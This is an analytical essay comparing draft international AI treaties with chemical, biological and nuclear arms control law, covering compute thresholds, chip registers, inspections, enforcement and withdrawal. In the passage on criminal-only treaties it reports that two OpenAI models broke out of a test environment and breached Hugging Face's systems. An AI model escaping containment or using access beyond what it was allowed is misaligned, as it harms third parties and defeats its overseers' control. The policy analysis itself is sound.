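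This would put real pressure on a small country that wanted to attract data centres, but less on the United States, because members that refused American AI products would give up many of the leading models. Trager and colleagues accept that the strict version of the scheme could collapse if a few key markets left. Their plan also leaves out military AI.

Later the same year, Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence*, proposed banning the largest models instead. Each state would prohibit companies and its own armed forces from developing, possessing or using any system trained with more than 10²⁴ operations. Developers of systems trained with between 10²¹ and 10²⁴ operations would have to show that they followed safeguards such as information security, risk assessments and outside audits. States would report where large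 concentrations of advanced chips are and tell the UN Security Council about anyone they suspected of building a highly dangerous system. They would also have to test emergency plans for halting a training run.

A companion paper, *Taking control* (2023), proposed that one country adopt a national compute cap before drafting the treaty, reversing the usual order of treaty and statute. Under its timetable, most major AI powers would have signed within a year of Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, but that year passed without a treaty.

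Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed these and other proposals and recommended a Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which they set out as a list of provisions rather than a full legal text. Government AI safety institutes, such as Britain's, would set a compute threshold, for which the paper gives no figure. A developer training a model above the threshold would have to let government evaluators test it during training and let auditors examine the company's security and management. Cloud companies would have to identify their customers and report how much computing power each uses. Development could continue unless an institute judged the risk unacceptable, in which case the state would have to ensure that it paused.

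That duty depends on tests that may not be good enough. Britain's institute warned in 2024 that evaluations could not certify a system as safe, as Scholefield and colleagues note. They also describe a dispute over who bears the burden of proof. The researcher Luca Righetti would have testers show convincingly that a model is dangerous, for example with a trial of whether non-experts could use it to make a biological weapon. Miotti and his co-author Akash Wasil would make the developer show that it is safe. The provisions do not settle who bears that burden when a test is inconclusive. An institute "should be convinced" that a model poses no unacceptable risk, but the state has to pause development only if the institute finds that it does.

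The MIRI draft returns to an outright ban, in this case on developing superintelligence. Under its Article I, each party "prohibits and prevents all such development within their borders and jurisdictions". Article IV of the Biological Weapons Convention uses the same two verbs, although the draft's commentary cites the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and a ban on blinding lasers instead. If lawyers read Article I the same way as the Convention, it would impose the same two duties, to legislate and to supervise. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an undated version on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says "shall prohibit and prevent", the more usual wording for a legal duty.

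The MIRI draft presumes that any unauthorised development beyond its training limits is aimed at superintelligence, because nobody can prove in advance that a training run will produce it. Whether a chemical counts as a weapon depends on intent, but the draft relies instead on a count of operations, which an inspector can at least try to measure.

### Three training runs under the drafts

Scher and colleagues divide training into three tiers. They would ban runs above 10²⁴ operations, require approval and monitoring between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller runs alone. A common rule of thumb lets a firm estimate its tier before it starts:

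training compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. The 6 stands for roughly two operations per parameter to process each token and four more to work out how to adjust the model. Training a model with 1 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × 10⁹ × 10¹² = 6 × 10²¹ operations. The table shows where this run and two larger ones would fall under the three proposals that give figures.

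| Parameters and tokens | Operations | Scher and colleagues | Miotti | Trager and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion; 1 trillion | 6 × 10²¹ | No approval needed | Safeguards | No model licence |
| 7 billion; 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10²² | Approval and monitoring | Safeguards | No model licence |
| 70 billion; 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | Ban | Ban | Model licence |

Under the MIRI draft, the firm with the smallest model could start training without permission, and its government would not have to report the run. A large enough group of chips would still have to be at a declared site, and if the firm's engineers invented a much more efficient way to train general-purpose models, their work could count as restricted research. Doubling the training data would take the run to 1.2 × 10²² operations and into the monitored tier.

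The firm with the 7-billion-parameter model needs permission. Before the training run begins, its state must report the run by giving the agreement's technical body the training code, supervised access to the data and an estimate of the number of operations. The state would therefore need a law that makes the firm hand these over. American and Chinese inspectors then visit the site to check that the code uses only methods on an approved list, and both must agree in writing. During training, the technical body can ask for copies of the model and order a pause.

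A French firm would thus need the consent of two foreign governments, and both would receive information about its run. Chemical inspectors can do their main check without learning a product's recipe, but training code is much of a model's recipe. The website version is less burdensome for developers. A run counts as approved if the agency does not respond within 30 days, as with an American company's plan for a new Schedule 1 plant, although the agency can extend the period any number of times. The agency also keeps information about declared runs confidential unless it finds a violation.

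The 70-billion-parameter run is more than six times over the limit, so the state must forbid it. If officials discover such a run in progress, they must halt and report it. Runs of this size are not unusual. Scher and colleagues estimate that between 50 and 100 models exceeded 10²⁴ operations by mid-2025, and this run would still fall short of the 10²⁵ at which the EU presumes systemic risk. With approval, the firm could train the same model on just under 2.4 trillion tokens. It could also keep using a model trained before the agreement. Further training of an old model would be limited to 10²³ operations, or about 238 billion tokens for a model of this size.

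The figures in the table assume that every operation counts, whatever its numerical precision. Miotti counts only 32-bit operations, whereas developers now do most of their training in faster formats of 16 bits or fewer. Read literally, his treaty might not count most of the operations in a modern training run. Scher and colleagues avoid this by counting either the 16-bit equivalent or the total in the format used, whichever is higher.

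### Finding and declaring the chips

A government can check a firm's estimate only if it knows where the chips are. The MIRI draft requires each state to keep every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 AI chips at a site that the state has declared and that inspectors monitor. Three standard eight-chip servers in one building would exceed this threshold. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would cover some university laboratories and start-ups as well as the largest companies.

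Each state would have 120 days from the agreement's entry into force to find these clusters, move them to declared sites and submit a register with their locations and, where available, serial numbers. It would have to update the register at least every 90 days. Before anyone moved AI chips, it would have to give 14 days' notice and wait for approval. A large data centre could stay where it is and remain privately owned, but the owner of a small cluster might have to move the chips to a bigger site and use them remotely.

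The figure of 16 H100s is a compromise between what would be dangerous and what officials could find. On fairly optimistic assumptions about efficiency, 16 H100s would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ operations, so a hidden cluster of that size is a poor way to train a forbidden model. But it could reach 10²² in about a week. At the same speed, the 7-billion-parameter run would take two months at a site that nobody has to declare, so the state would depend on the firm to report the run.

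Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably locate a data centre with 10,000 chips, are unsure about one with 1,000, and expect difficulty below 100. The certification plan's licensing threshold of 1,000 chips is therefore closer than the MIRI draft's to what a government could verify, but it would leave much more computing power unmonitored. Under either design, a firm might avoid the threshold by splitting its chips between several small sites. To prevent this, the MIRI draft counts networked chips as one cluster and restricts research into training across separate sites.

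### The chemical weapons statute as a precedent

Scher and colleagues cite the 1998 American statute that implemented the Chemical Weapons Convention as evidence that a state can make private industry comply with a treaty. They write that the statute and the Commerce Department's regulations "ensured U.S. entities were in compliance". The statute is a fair precedent for binding private firms but a poor one for binding them quickly, because the regulations came more than two and a half years after the Convention entered into force. The MIRI draft allows about an eighth of that time for finding, registering and moving the chips. "Ensured" is also too strong, since the system inspects only a small share of declared plants.

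The AI rules would also take more from firms. If the US government took over chips or ordered their owners to move them, the Constitution might require it to pay compensation. Scher and colleagues suggest the government's power to take private property for public use as one legal route for such measures.

The proposed ban on research would raise a free speech question, because it covers publishing and teaching prohibited methods. The closest American precedent is a 1946 law that treats information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone creates it. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never ruled on whether such secrecy is constitutional. If Congress passed the required law, a court might therefore strike down part of it.

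### When a state breaks the rules

The sanction in the certification plan is loss of trade, which is a credible threat mainly against countries that depend on the market more than it depends on them. Miotti provides for negotiation between the states in dispute and a promise to set up an enforcement agency later. Scholefield and colleagues give states "ultimate responsibility" for enforcement but propose no penalty for a state that neglects it.

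The MIRI draft goes much further. It gives a state 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself, half the time the chemical treaty allows. The Executive Council can then demand more monitoring, the surrender of chips or sanctions. As a last resort, any party may take "Protective Actions", which range from cyber sabotage to military strikes on AI hardware, and the other parties agree not to retaliate. The commentary cites the Israeli and American air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. The chemical weapons and nuclear security conventions do not authorise one party to carry out military strikes on another.

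The council is a weak point because it acts only by consensus and its first members are the United States and China, which host most frontier developers. Either country could block a finding against itself or an inspection of its own sites. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's Executive Council vote to stop it. The website version solves this problem with a 15-member council that approves inspections by majority, but that gives the two leading AI powers a reason to stay out. Scher and colleagues expect both countries to rely on their own intelligence services as well. The main deterrent for each country under the draft is therefore what the other might do.

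### Clauses that arms control treaties contain

The table compares the drafts on five things that the chemical, biological and nuclear regimes have in some form.

| | Scher and colleagues | Scholefield and colleagues | Miotti | Trager and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal law clause | Penalties for restricted research only | None | Duty to prohibit, without penalties | None; penalties and loss of licence under national law |
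| National authority | Domestic agency for research controls | AI safety institutes | None named | National regulator |
| Reporting deadline | Before each monitored run; chip register in 120 days, then every 90 | None | None | Before development, with no set number of days |
| Updating the threshold | Director-General at once, then the council | AI safety institutes | Yearly conference; later an agency | International organisation |
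| Help for weaker states | None; council members pay the regular budget | None | A general promise to share benefits | Monitoring of firms on request, and expert help |

The MIRI draft obliges each state to penalise people who do restricted research and to amend its statutes if necessary. The most surprising omission is a similar clause for companies that exceed the training limit or hide a cluster of chips. A state could hardly "prohibit" those things without some kind of law, but one government might make them crimes while another set a small fine, and both could claim to comply. Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention avoids this problem by requiring penal legislation for everything the treaty forbids.

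The same draft also leaves unclear what a state must do when its companies act abroad. Its duties cover "any entity within its jurisdiction", and it has no separate rule for a state's nationals in other countries. The commentary considers a company in one country whose employee in a second operates chips in a third, and concludes that each of the three states must stop its part of any prohibited research. If the third country has not joined, the agreement depends on the other two states and on the agreement's export controls having kept the chips out of the third. Unlike the nuclear conventions, the draft does not oblige states to extradite or prosecute suspects.

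The domestic agency for research has the difficult job of keeping in touch with researchers, explaining which work is off limits, punishing violations and receiving reports of accidental discoveries. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, few enough to monitor, but about 70,000 people attend the main conferences. Foreign officials could interview researchers and track their employment. The draft does not require the agency to be independent of ministries that promote AI, although the nuclear convention has such a rule for nuclear regulators.

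The certification plan covers help for poorer countries in the most detail. A government without enough experts could ask the international organisation to monitor its firms, but would keep the power to punish them. Aviation offers an example of such help. After a 2016 audit of Kyrgyzstan, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States joined the UN aviation agency's staff to train people there. The website version of the MIRI draft provides only for voluntary contributions to training and similar work.

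The drafts still lack much of the technical detail that the Chemical Weapons Convention puts in its Verification Annex. Scher and colleagues leave the precise definition of an AI chip and many of the monitoring methods to annexes they have not written, and they describe their thresholds as guesses. At the start of the website version, its writers acknowledge that they are neither policymakers nor well versed in international law.

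### Changing the limits and ending them

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given level of capability fall by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take about 3.7 × 10²² in three years, well inside the tier that firms can enter with approval. The MIRI draft therefore restricts research as well as the size of training runs. The draft also relies on its writers' judgement that running the models of August 2025 was fairly safe. Far more capable models are in use now, so a government that adopted the text today would need to reconsider whether controls on training are enough.

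The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed set the threshold for regulation anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold range. Miotti would have states meet at least once a year to review the limits. Under the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body can change a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it.

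National law might not keep up with either timetable, judging by how slowly governments adopted the 2019 additions to the chemical schedules. A change to a compute threshold that lasted 30 days would expire before most parliaments had debated it, so it would bind companies only in countries whose statutes referred to the current international figure. None of the drafts provides for such statutes.

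The MIRI draft also lets the council amend the agreement. As long as the United States and China are the council's only members, they could impose new duties on all the other parties without their consent. Several states made a similar complaint about Resolution 1540, but here states could avoid such duties by not joining the agreement. The website version requires every party to accept an amendment or not reject it within 90 days.

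A limit on useful technology needs some way to end, unlike a ban on nerve gas, which can be permanent with little loss. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) surveyed earlier arms control and environmental agreements, including the Biological Weapons Convention, and found none with criteria for ending the whole treaty. Finke recommends a fixed initial period, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing the limits. Scher and colleagues list possible conditions, such as several years of success in making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, but leave them out of the articles of their agreement, which has no end date.

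A state that wanted to leave the MIRI agreement would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters before withdrawing. Finke prefers four months' notice, about as long as the fastest builders have taken to complete a frontier data centre. He argues that with a longer notice period, a country outside the agreement could catch up while members were still waiting to leave.

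## Supervising lawful industry or suppressing illicit actors: which design fits AI

The draft AI treaties would mostly require states to watch companies that operate openly. Governments would count chips, approve training runs and inspect data centres, but would have few new duties to pursue someone who steals a model or removes its safeguards. Weapons law deals with known firms through supervision, which obliges a state to license, question and inspect them, and with illicit actors through suppression, which obliges it to outlaw certain acts and pursue anyone who commits them.

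The two designs came from different concerns. The negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention wanted to keep a large and useful chemical industry running. The Stimson Center traces Resolution 1540 partly to the "privatization of proliferation", in which manufacturers, shippers and brokers supplied goods and knowledge for weapons. President George W. Bush told the UN General Assembly in 2003 that the United States would ask the Security Council to make this trade a crime, according to Reaching Critical Will's *UN Security Council Resolution 1540*.

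Most instruments combine supervision of lawful industry with suppression of illicit actors. The Chemical Weapons Convention provides for supervision in Article VI and suppression in Article VII, and paragraph 3 of Resolution 1540 requires controls on lawful handlers as well as smugglers. The table therefore compares the two designs rather than whole treaties.

| | Supervision | Suppression |
|---|---|---|
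| Clearest examples | Chemical declarations and inspections; nuclear licensing and accounting | Paragraph 2 of Resolution 1540; Nuclear Terrorism Convention |
| Whom it addresses | Firms and laboratories known to the state | Anyone, known or unknown |
| What triggers a duty | A measurable fact, such as making 30 tonnes of phosgene | A forbidden act, often with a particular intent |
| What the state must do | License, collect reports, inspect and admit foreign inspectors | Pass criminal laws, investigate, and extradite or prosecute |
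| How it shows compliance | Declarations, accounts and inspection findings | The text of its laws and a few court cases |
| How it protects peaceful use | Permitted purposes, confidentiality rules and limits on inspections | A narrow definition of the crime |

Supervisory treaties often also offer a reward. The OPCW supports peaceful chemistry, and the IAEA supports peaceful nuclear energy. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes this support as an incentive to take part.

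### Evidence against reach

Supervision works when the state knows who the firms are and has something to measure, most firms cooperate, and firms would lose more by hiding than by reporting. The system then produces records that other governments can check.

The records cover only what someone has declared. Iran had accepted IAEA safeguards, but an opposition group, not the inspectors, exposed its secret nuclear work in 2002. Wasil and colleagues recount that the inspectors then confirmed Iran had broken its obligations. A company with an undeclared data centre would exploit the same weakness.

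A criminal ban applies even to people who don't declare their activities, but it gives other countries little to check. Foreign governments can read the statute, but beyond that they depend on intelligence, journalists and chance discoveries.

### Developers, copyists and the people in between

Frontier AI developers resemble a supervised industry because they are few, have known addresses, and depend on expensive equipment. Some also want more oversight. In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies urged the US government to support international tools for pacing automated AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the message, according to AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026).

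This cooperation has limits. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune (2026) that the signatories he had talked to did not want a pause, and that the companies wanted to be able to slow down later with a third party's support. A company that wants this option may still object to foreign inspectors reading its code.

People who steal model weights, strip the safeguards from a released model or use one to plan an attack are a different group. Running or modifying a model takes far less computing power than training it, so they need no large data centre. Released weights also spread quickly. The Chinese company DeepSeek published its R1 model in January 2025. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, note that Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business, Tencent and others offered it to customers within weeks. Those were lawful uses,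 but anyone could download the same files, and no regulator could keep a register of everyone who did.

Many actors fall between these groups, including university researchers and start-ups that adapt released models. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small drug company in North Carolina, used AI to search for toxic molecules. Within hours it had 40,000 candidates, many predicted to be far more toxic than the nerve agent VX, according to Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*. The company had no hostile purpose, so a criminal ban would not have applied to it, and its model was almost certainly too small to reach any proposed training threshold.

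Chemical law covers small-scale work that is legitimate but dangerous by listing the chemicals involved. A laboratory that makes 150 grams of sarin for medical research must declare it, even if the company that runs the laboratory is small. The AI equivalent would be a list of dangerous capabilities, such as designing toxins, with duties for anyone who builds a model to provide them. Governments would find this list harder to write than a compute threshold, because a general model may have a listed capability that nobody intended.

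### What a treaty with one design would miss

Suppose states agreed only to supervise large training runs. A developer declares its run, passes an inspection and stores the finished model. An employee then sells a copy to a buyer abroad. The treaty would not oblige the buyer's country to criminalise the purchase, search his servers or extradite him. Ordinary laws on theft and hacking might be enough, but the country could lack a law against possessing stolen model weights, just as Malaysia's police found no law that covered centrifuge parts made for the Khan network.

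If states copied only the criminal half of Resolution 1540, they would ban private actors from using AI to make weapons or attack infrastructure. They would pass the statute and report it. A licensed developer would be acting under lawful authority, and an accident inside its laboratory would probably not be a crime. For example, Fortune reports that two OpenAI models broke out of an internal test environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Such a treaty would not have required the United States to know about these tests or to make OpenAI contain the models.

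Diplomacy between the United States and China on AI began with the aim of suppressing illicit actors. After President Trump met President Xi Jinping in May 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol so that "nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models" (Brookings, 2026). In September the two governments agreed on a channel for handling AI incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). In November the two presidents agreed that humans should stay in charge of military AI, but neither side explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

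None of these steps commits either country to supervise its developers. But Bessent's aim leads towards supervision, because the most valuable models are stored on company servers. A government that wants to prevent their theft has to set security rules and check that companies follow them.

### Chips and models compared with chemicals and uranium

At least 66 parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention have activities to declare, while most frontier AI developers are in just two countries, the United States and China. An AI treaty would therefore need fewer members to cover the industry, but either country could make it ineffective by staying out. Trade restrictions like those in the chemical treaty would put little pressure on the United States. Chatham House (2026), the London research institute, thinks enforceable agreements are politically untenable for both countries at present. The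 United States can regulate its companies at home, so it gains little from binding them by treaty, and China cannot accept outsiders' access to model weights and training.

AI hardware is in some ways easier to track than chemicals. A trader can split, dilute or relabel a drum of thiodiglycol, but an AI chip is a distinct object that can carry a serial number. The supply chain is also narrow, since TSMC of Taiwan dominates production of the most advanced chips and depends on machines from the Dutch company ASML. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) describes this supply chain but still rejects the comparison with uranium, because smugglers have moved advanced chips to China and competitors can eventually learn to make their own.

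An inspector can find a nerve agent in a sample, but it is much harder to tell what someone does with a chip, because the same chips can train a model, answer customers' questions or simulate the climate. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites software that identified AI training with 95% accuracy from signals such as power use and network traffic. That result comes from cooperative data centres, and nobody has systematically tested the software against an operator who disguises the work. Nvidia's H100 chips already count their own operations, but engineers designed the counters for debugging, not to resist tampering. A treaty body could therefore count chips with some confidence, but would need people on site to establish what the chips were doing.

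AI also changes faster than chemistry. The computing power behind frontier training runs has doubled about every six months, whereas the chemical schedules have changed once since the early 1990s. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) suggests lowering the training limit whenever a model reaches a given score on broad capability tests with less computing power than earlier models needed. An expert panel could make these changes regularly, and the European Commission can already change its threshold without a full parliamentary vote.

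Hardware is slower to change than a number in a regulation. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop reliable meters inside their chips and another four years to get them into wide enough use, a total of five and a half to eight years. Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that put the half-life of Western control over chip supply at five to ten years. Western countries might therefore be losing the power to require the meters by the time they are in wide use.

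Trade secrets are harder to protect in AI inspections than in chemical ones, because a chemical inspector can look for banned substances without learning how lawful ones are made. The 2026 AI Frontiers article proposes accepting the loss of secrecy and letting American and Chinese inspectors work beside a laboratory's staff and read its code, messages and computing records. It argues that this would change little, since secrets already leak when employees switch companies or foreign hackers break in.

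That argument is only partly convincing. A government may tolerate some theft and still refuse to grant the same access officially, and inspectors with that much access would also learn how to copy or sabotage a model. Cooperation on nuclear safety has raised similar concerns. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes a study of American cooperation with Russia and China, which found that sharing the more complex safety technologies required a high degree of trust because each side risked exposing sensitive information.

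Finally, governments depend more on AI developers than they did on makers of flame retardants. Shaw, Herzog and Potter write in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (2026) that the most important capabilities often emerge from private laboratories before regulators understand them, and that the few people qualified to judge the security consequences are in great demand. They conclude that states have lost some of their primacy over such technologies and are unlikely to regain it.

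Governments may be able to do more than pessimists think, since the Commerce Department took two of Anthropic's models off the market in June 2026. But they may not want to act against companies they rely on for growth and military strength. The French developer Mistral, for instance, lobbied European regulators to relax their rules, arguing that regulation would hold European firms back. The nuclear convention addresses this problem by requiring an independent regulator, but legal independence does not reduce a government's reliance on the product.

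### Is AI too general for a weapons treaty?

Many critics think AI should not be compared with weapons at all. The 2025 AI Frontiers article points out that nuclear technology has one dominant political use, the bomb, and supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, whereas AI has uses across the whole economy. Dodge and Hochberg add that the same model can write a legal brief, write a fraudulent email and help design a protein, with no change that an inspector could see. On this view, a treaty should not count AI systems as if they were missiles.

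This is a strong argument against a treaty that caps "AI weapons", but a weaker one against supervision on the chemical model, which has always covered more than weapons. The OPCW inspects plants that make acetone and pesticides, and the Convention's purpose test works even for chemicals with as many uses as chlorine. The critics themselves prefer bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization. Trager and colleagues also model their plan to certify countries on aviation, so the two sides disagree less about supervision than their language suggests.

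The objection is still partly right. Chemical companies could give up nerve agents without losing much, but the dangerous ability and the useful one may be in the same AI model, so the developer and its customers would lose something from any limit on the model.

The 2025 article also argues that the value of AI rises gradually with performance, whereas one crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position. This point helps supporters of a treaty. If it is right, a small hidden training run would bring only a small advantage, and inspectors could miss some violations without disaster. The article concedes that superintelligence might change this by giving its creator a lasting lead. A treaty aimed at superintelligence would therefore need much tighter verification than one aimed at ordinary misuse and accidents.

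A comparison can also be useful without being close. Hatz reviewed 43 works that apply nuclear history to AI and found that many use it as a source of warnings. One is the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal to put dangerous nuclear activities under an international body. The Soviet Union rejected it, on one reading because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. China could object for the same reason to a treaty that froze the current ranking of AI companies. Such warnings are a good reason to study nuclear history, but not a good reason to copy the IAEA.

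### What major powers have agreed to give up

Emery-Xu and colleagues compiled international arms control treaties since the mid-nineteenth century and found no clear case in which major powers limited the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. The Biological Weapons Convention fits this pattern, since the nuclear powers lost little by giving up weapons that British analysts had judged to have a "negligible additional deterrent effect next to the megaton bomb". So does the United States' withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty once missile defence began to look workable. The Chemical Weapons Convention seems to fit too, since its strongest members kept nuclear weapons or powerful conventional forces.

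The pattern rests on a few treaties and is partly a matter of interpretation, because historians can usually find something that served as a substitute for a weapon once a country has given it up. Still, advanced AI has no obvious substitute, and supporters of strict limits have not produced a counterexample.

Their best reply is that a duty to supervise companies does not require a state to give anything up. Emery-Xu and colleagues accept that the political obstacles are easier to manage when the rules apply to firms. A government may even welcome an outside monitor that can assure rivals that its companies are complying. But Emery-Xu and colleagues expect states to become more involved in AI, and consider it dangerous to design a system on the assumption that states will not. If an army trained its own frontier models, a treaty limited to private developers would not cover them.

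The 2026 AI Frontiers article cites a different precedent, in which American and Soviet, later Russian, inspectors visited each other's bases for more than two decades and counted warheads by hand. This shows that rivals can accept intrusive inspection. But Emery-Xu and colleagues explain that limits on warheads were possible because both sides already had enough to survive an attack and strike back, so each extra one added little. Nobody knows whether AI will reach a point where further advances add as little. The inspections were also fragile. Russia stopped them in August 2022, and the last treaty that provided for them expired in February 2026 without a replacement.

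The objection therefore holds against caps on the most capable systems, especially if the caps apply to governments. It is much weaker against requiring companies to give notice of training runs, secure their models and admit testers, since a state can impose all of these without falling behind.

### Would the states that comply lose?

Dodge and Hochberg make the harshest case against an AI treaty. They argue that American companies would mostly obey it because American courts enforce treaties. In China, the Communist Party decides which rules apply to the country's laboratories, so it could sign the treaty and let them ignore it. China is also behind in leading models and chips, they argue, and would gain whenever the United States slowed down. They compare such a treaty to the Treaty of Versailles, which Germany violated without punishment even though the other parties knew. They propose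 instead that the United States deny China chips, software, cloud access and skilled staff for as long as it can.

The Soviet biological weapons programme supports their view. It continued in secret, in breach of the Biological Weapons Convention, until defectors exposed it. But the convention had no inspectors, so this case is stronger evidence against unverified promises than against treaties in general. Their claim that China intends to cheat is a prediction based on China's trade record and political system, and no one can test it before an agreement exists.

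They say that computing power and talent cannot be inspected, citing a case in Singapore in which prosecutors charged three men with fraud over servers containing restricted Nvidia chips. They also mention at least 11 Chinese organisations that sought access to restricted chips through cloud services. But export controls, their alternative to a treaty, fail for the same reasons. If the United States can trace chips well enough to deny them to China, it can trace many of the chips that a treaty would cover. Denying China chips would also do nothing about accidents inside American laboratories.

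Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest a better way to judge whether a compliant state would lose. It has to consider how long it would take to discover a violation, how soon the violation would pay off, whether anyone could stop it in time, and how everyone would stand if the agreement collapsed. The answers differ from duty to duty:

- A duty to secure model weights leaves the compliant state better off even if its rival cheats, because its own models are harder to steal.
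- A duty to report serious incidents costs little and can be kept up if the treaty fails.
- A cap on training could cost the compliant state its lead if a rival broke the cap in secret for a year.

The objection to a cap therefore holds unless inspectors can find a large hidden project early. Tracking chip sales, electricity use and construction would help with very large projects, but much less with small ones. The objection largely fails against the other two duties, and Dodge and Hochberg should want model weights secured anyway, since they complain that Chinese companies learn from American models.

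### Havens, and how many countries have to join

Supervising AI training does not require every state to join today. It requires the countries that host large developers and those that control the supply of chips, chiefly Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and the United States. Tuvalu's lack of a chemical weapons law is a minor gap, and the absence of a law on training runs there would matter even less. Scher and colleagues therefore start their agreement with a coalition led by the United States and China.

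A developer could still try to move to a country outside the treaty. Registering a company there takes days, but training a frontier model requires chips, electricity and specialised staff. Members could refuse to sell chips to that country, and satellites could spot a large data centre under construction. Remote access is harder to stop, because a company registered in such a country can rent computing power elsewhere. Some of the draft treaties would make cloud providers check their customers, but a customer could still divide the work between several providers.

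This advantage will shrink if training needs fewer chips. Suppose a model of a given ability takes 100,000 chips to train now, and the requirement falls by a factor of three each year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite. The same model would take about 3,700 chips after three years and about 140 after six. Dozens of countries could host a 140-chip project unnoticed, whereas few could host the original. The treaty would also need more members if more countries learned to make advanced chips, or if a developer outside the treaty published the weights of a dangerous model, because one release would undo every member's restraint.

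Suppression needs wide membership from the start. A stolen model works equally well anywhere, and a thief can look for a country that will neither try nor extradite him. Resolution 1540 bound every UN member for this reason. An AI treaty could therefore have two levels of membership. A small group of host and supplier states would accept licensing and inspection, while every state would agree to criminalize a short list of acts and help investigate them.

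Countries in the outer circle would want something in return. Shaw and colleagues warn that rules shaped mainly by powerful Western states and their richest companies would lack legitimacy. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty offered members without nuclear weapons help with civilian nuclear energy. Emery-Xu and colleagues propose giving countries access to advanced AI through an online interface, so they could use a model without holding a copy. That would limit theft and misuse, but the host government could cut off the service in a dispute. A country that feared this would have a reason to build or acquire its own model.
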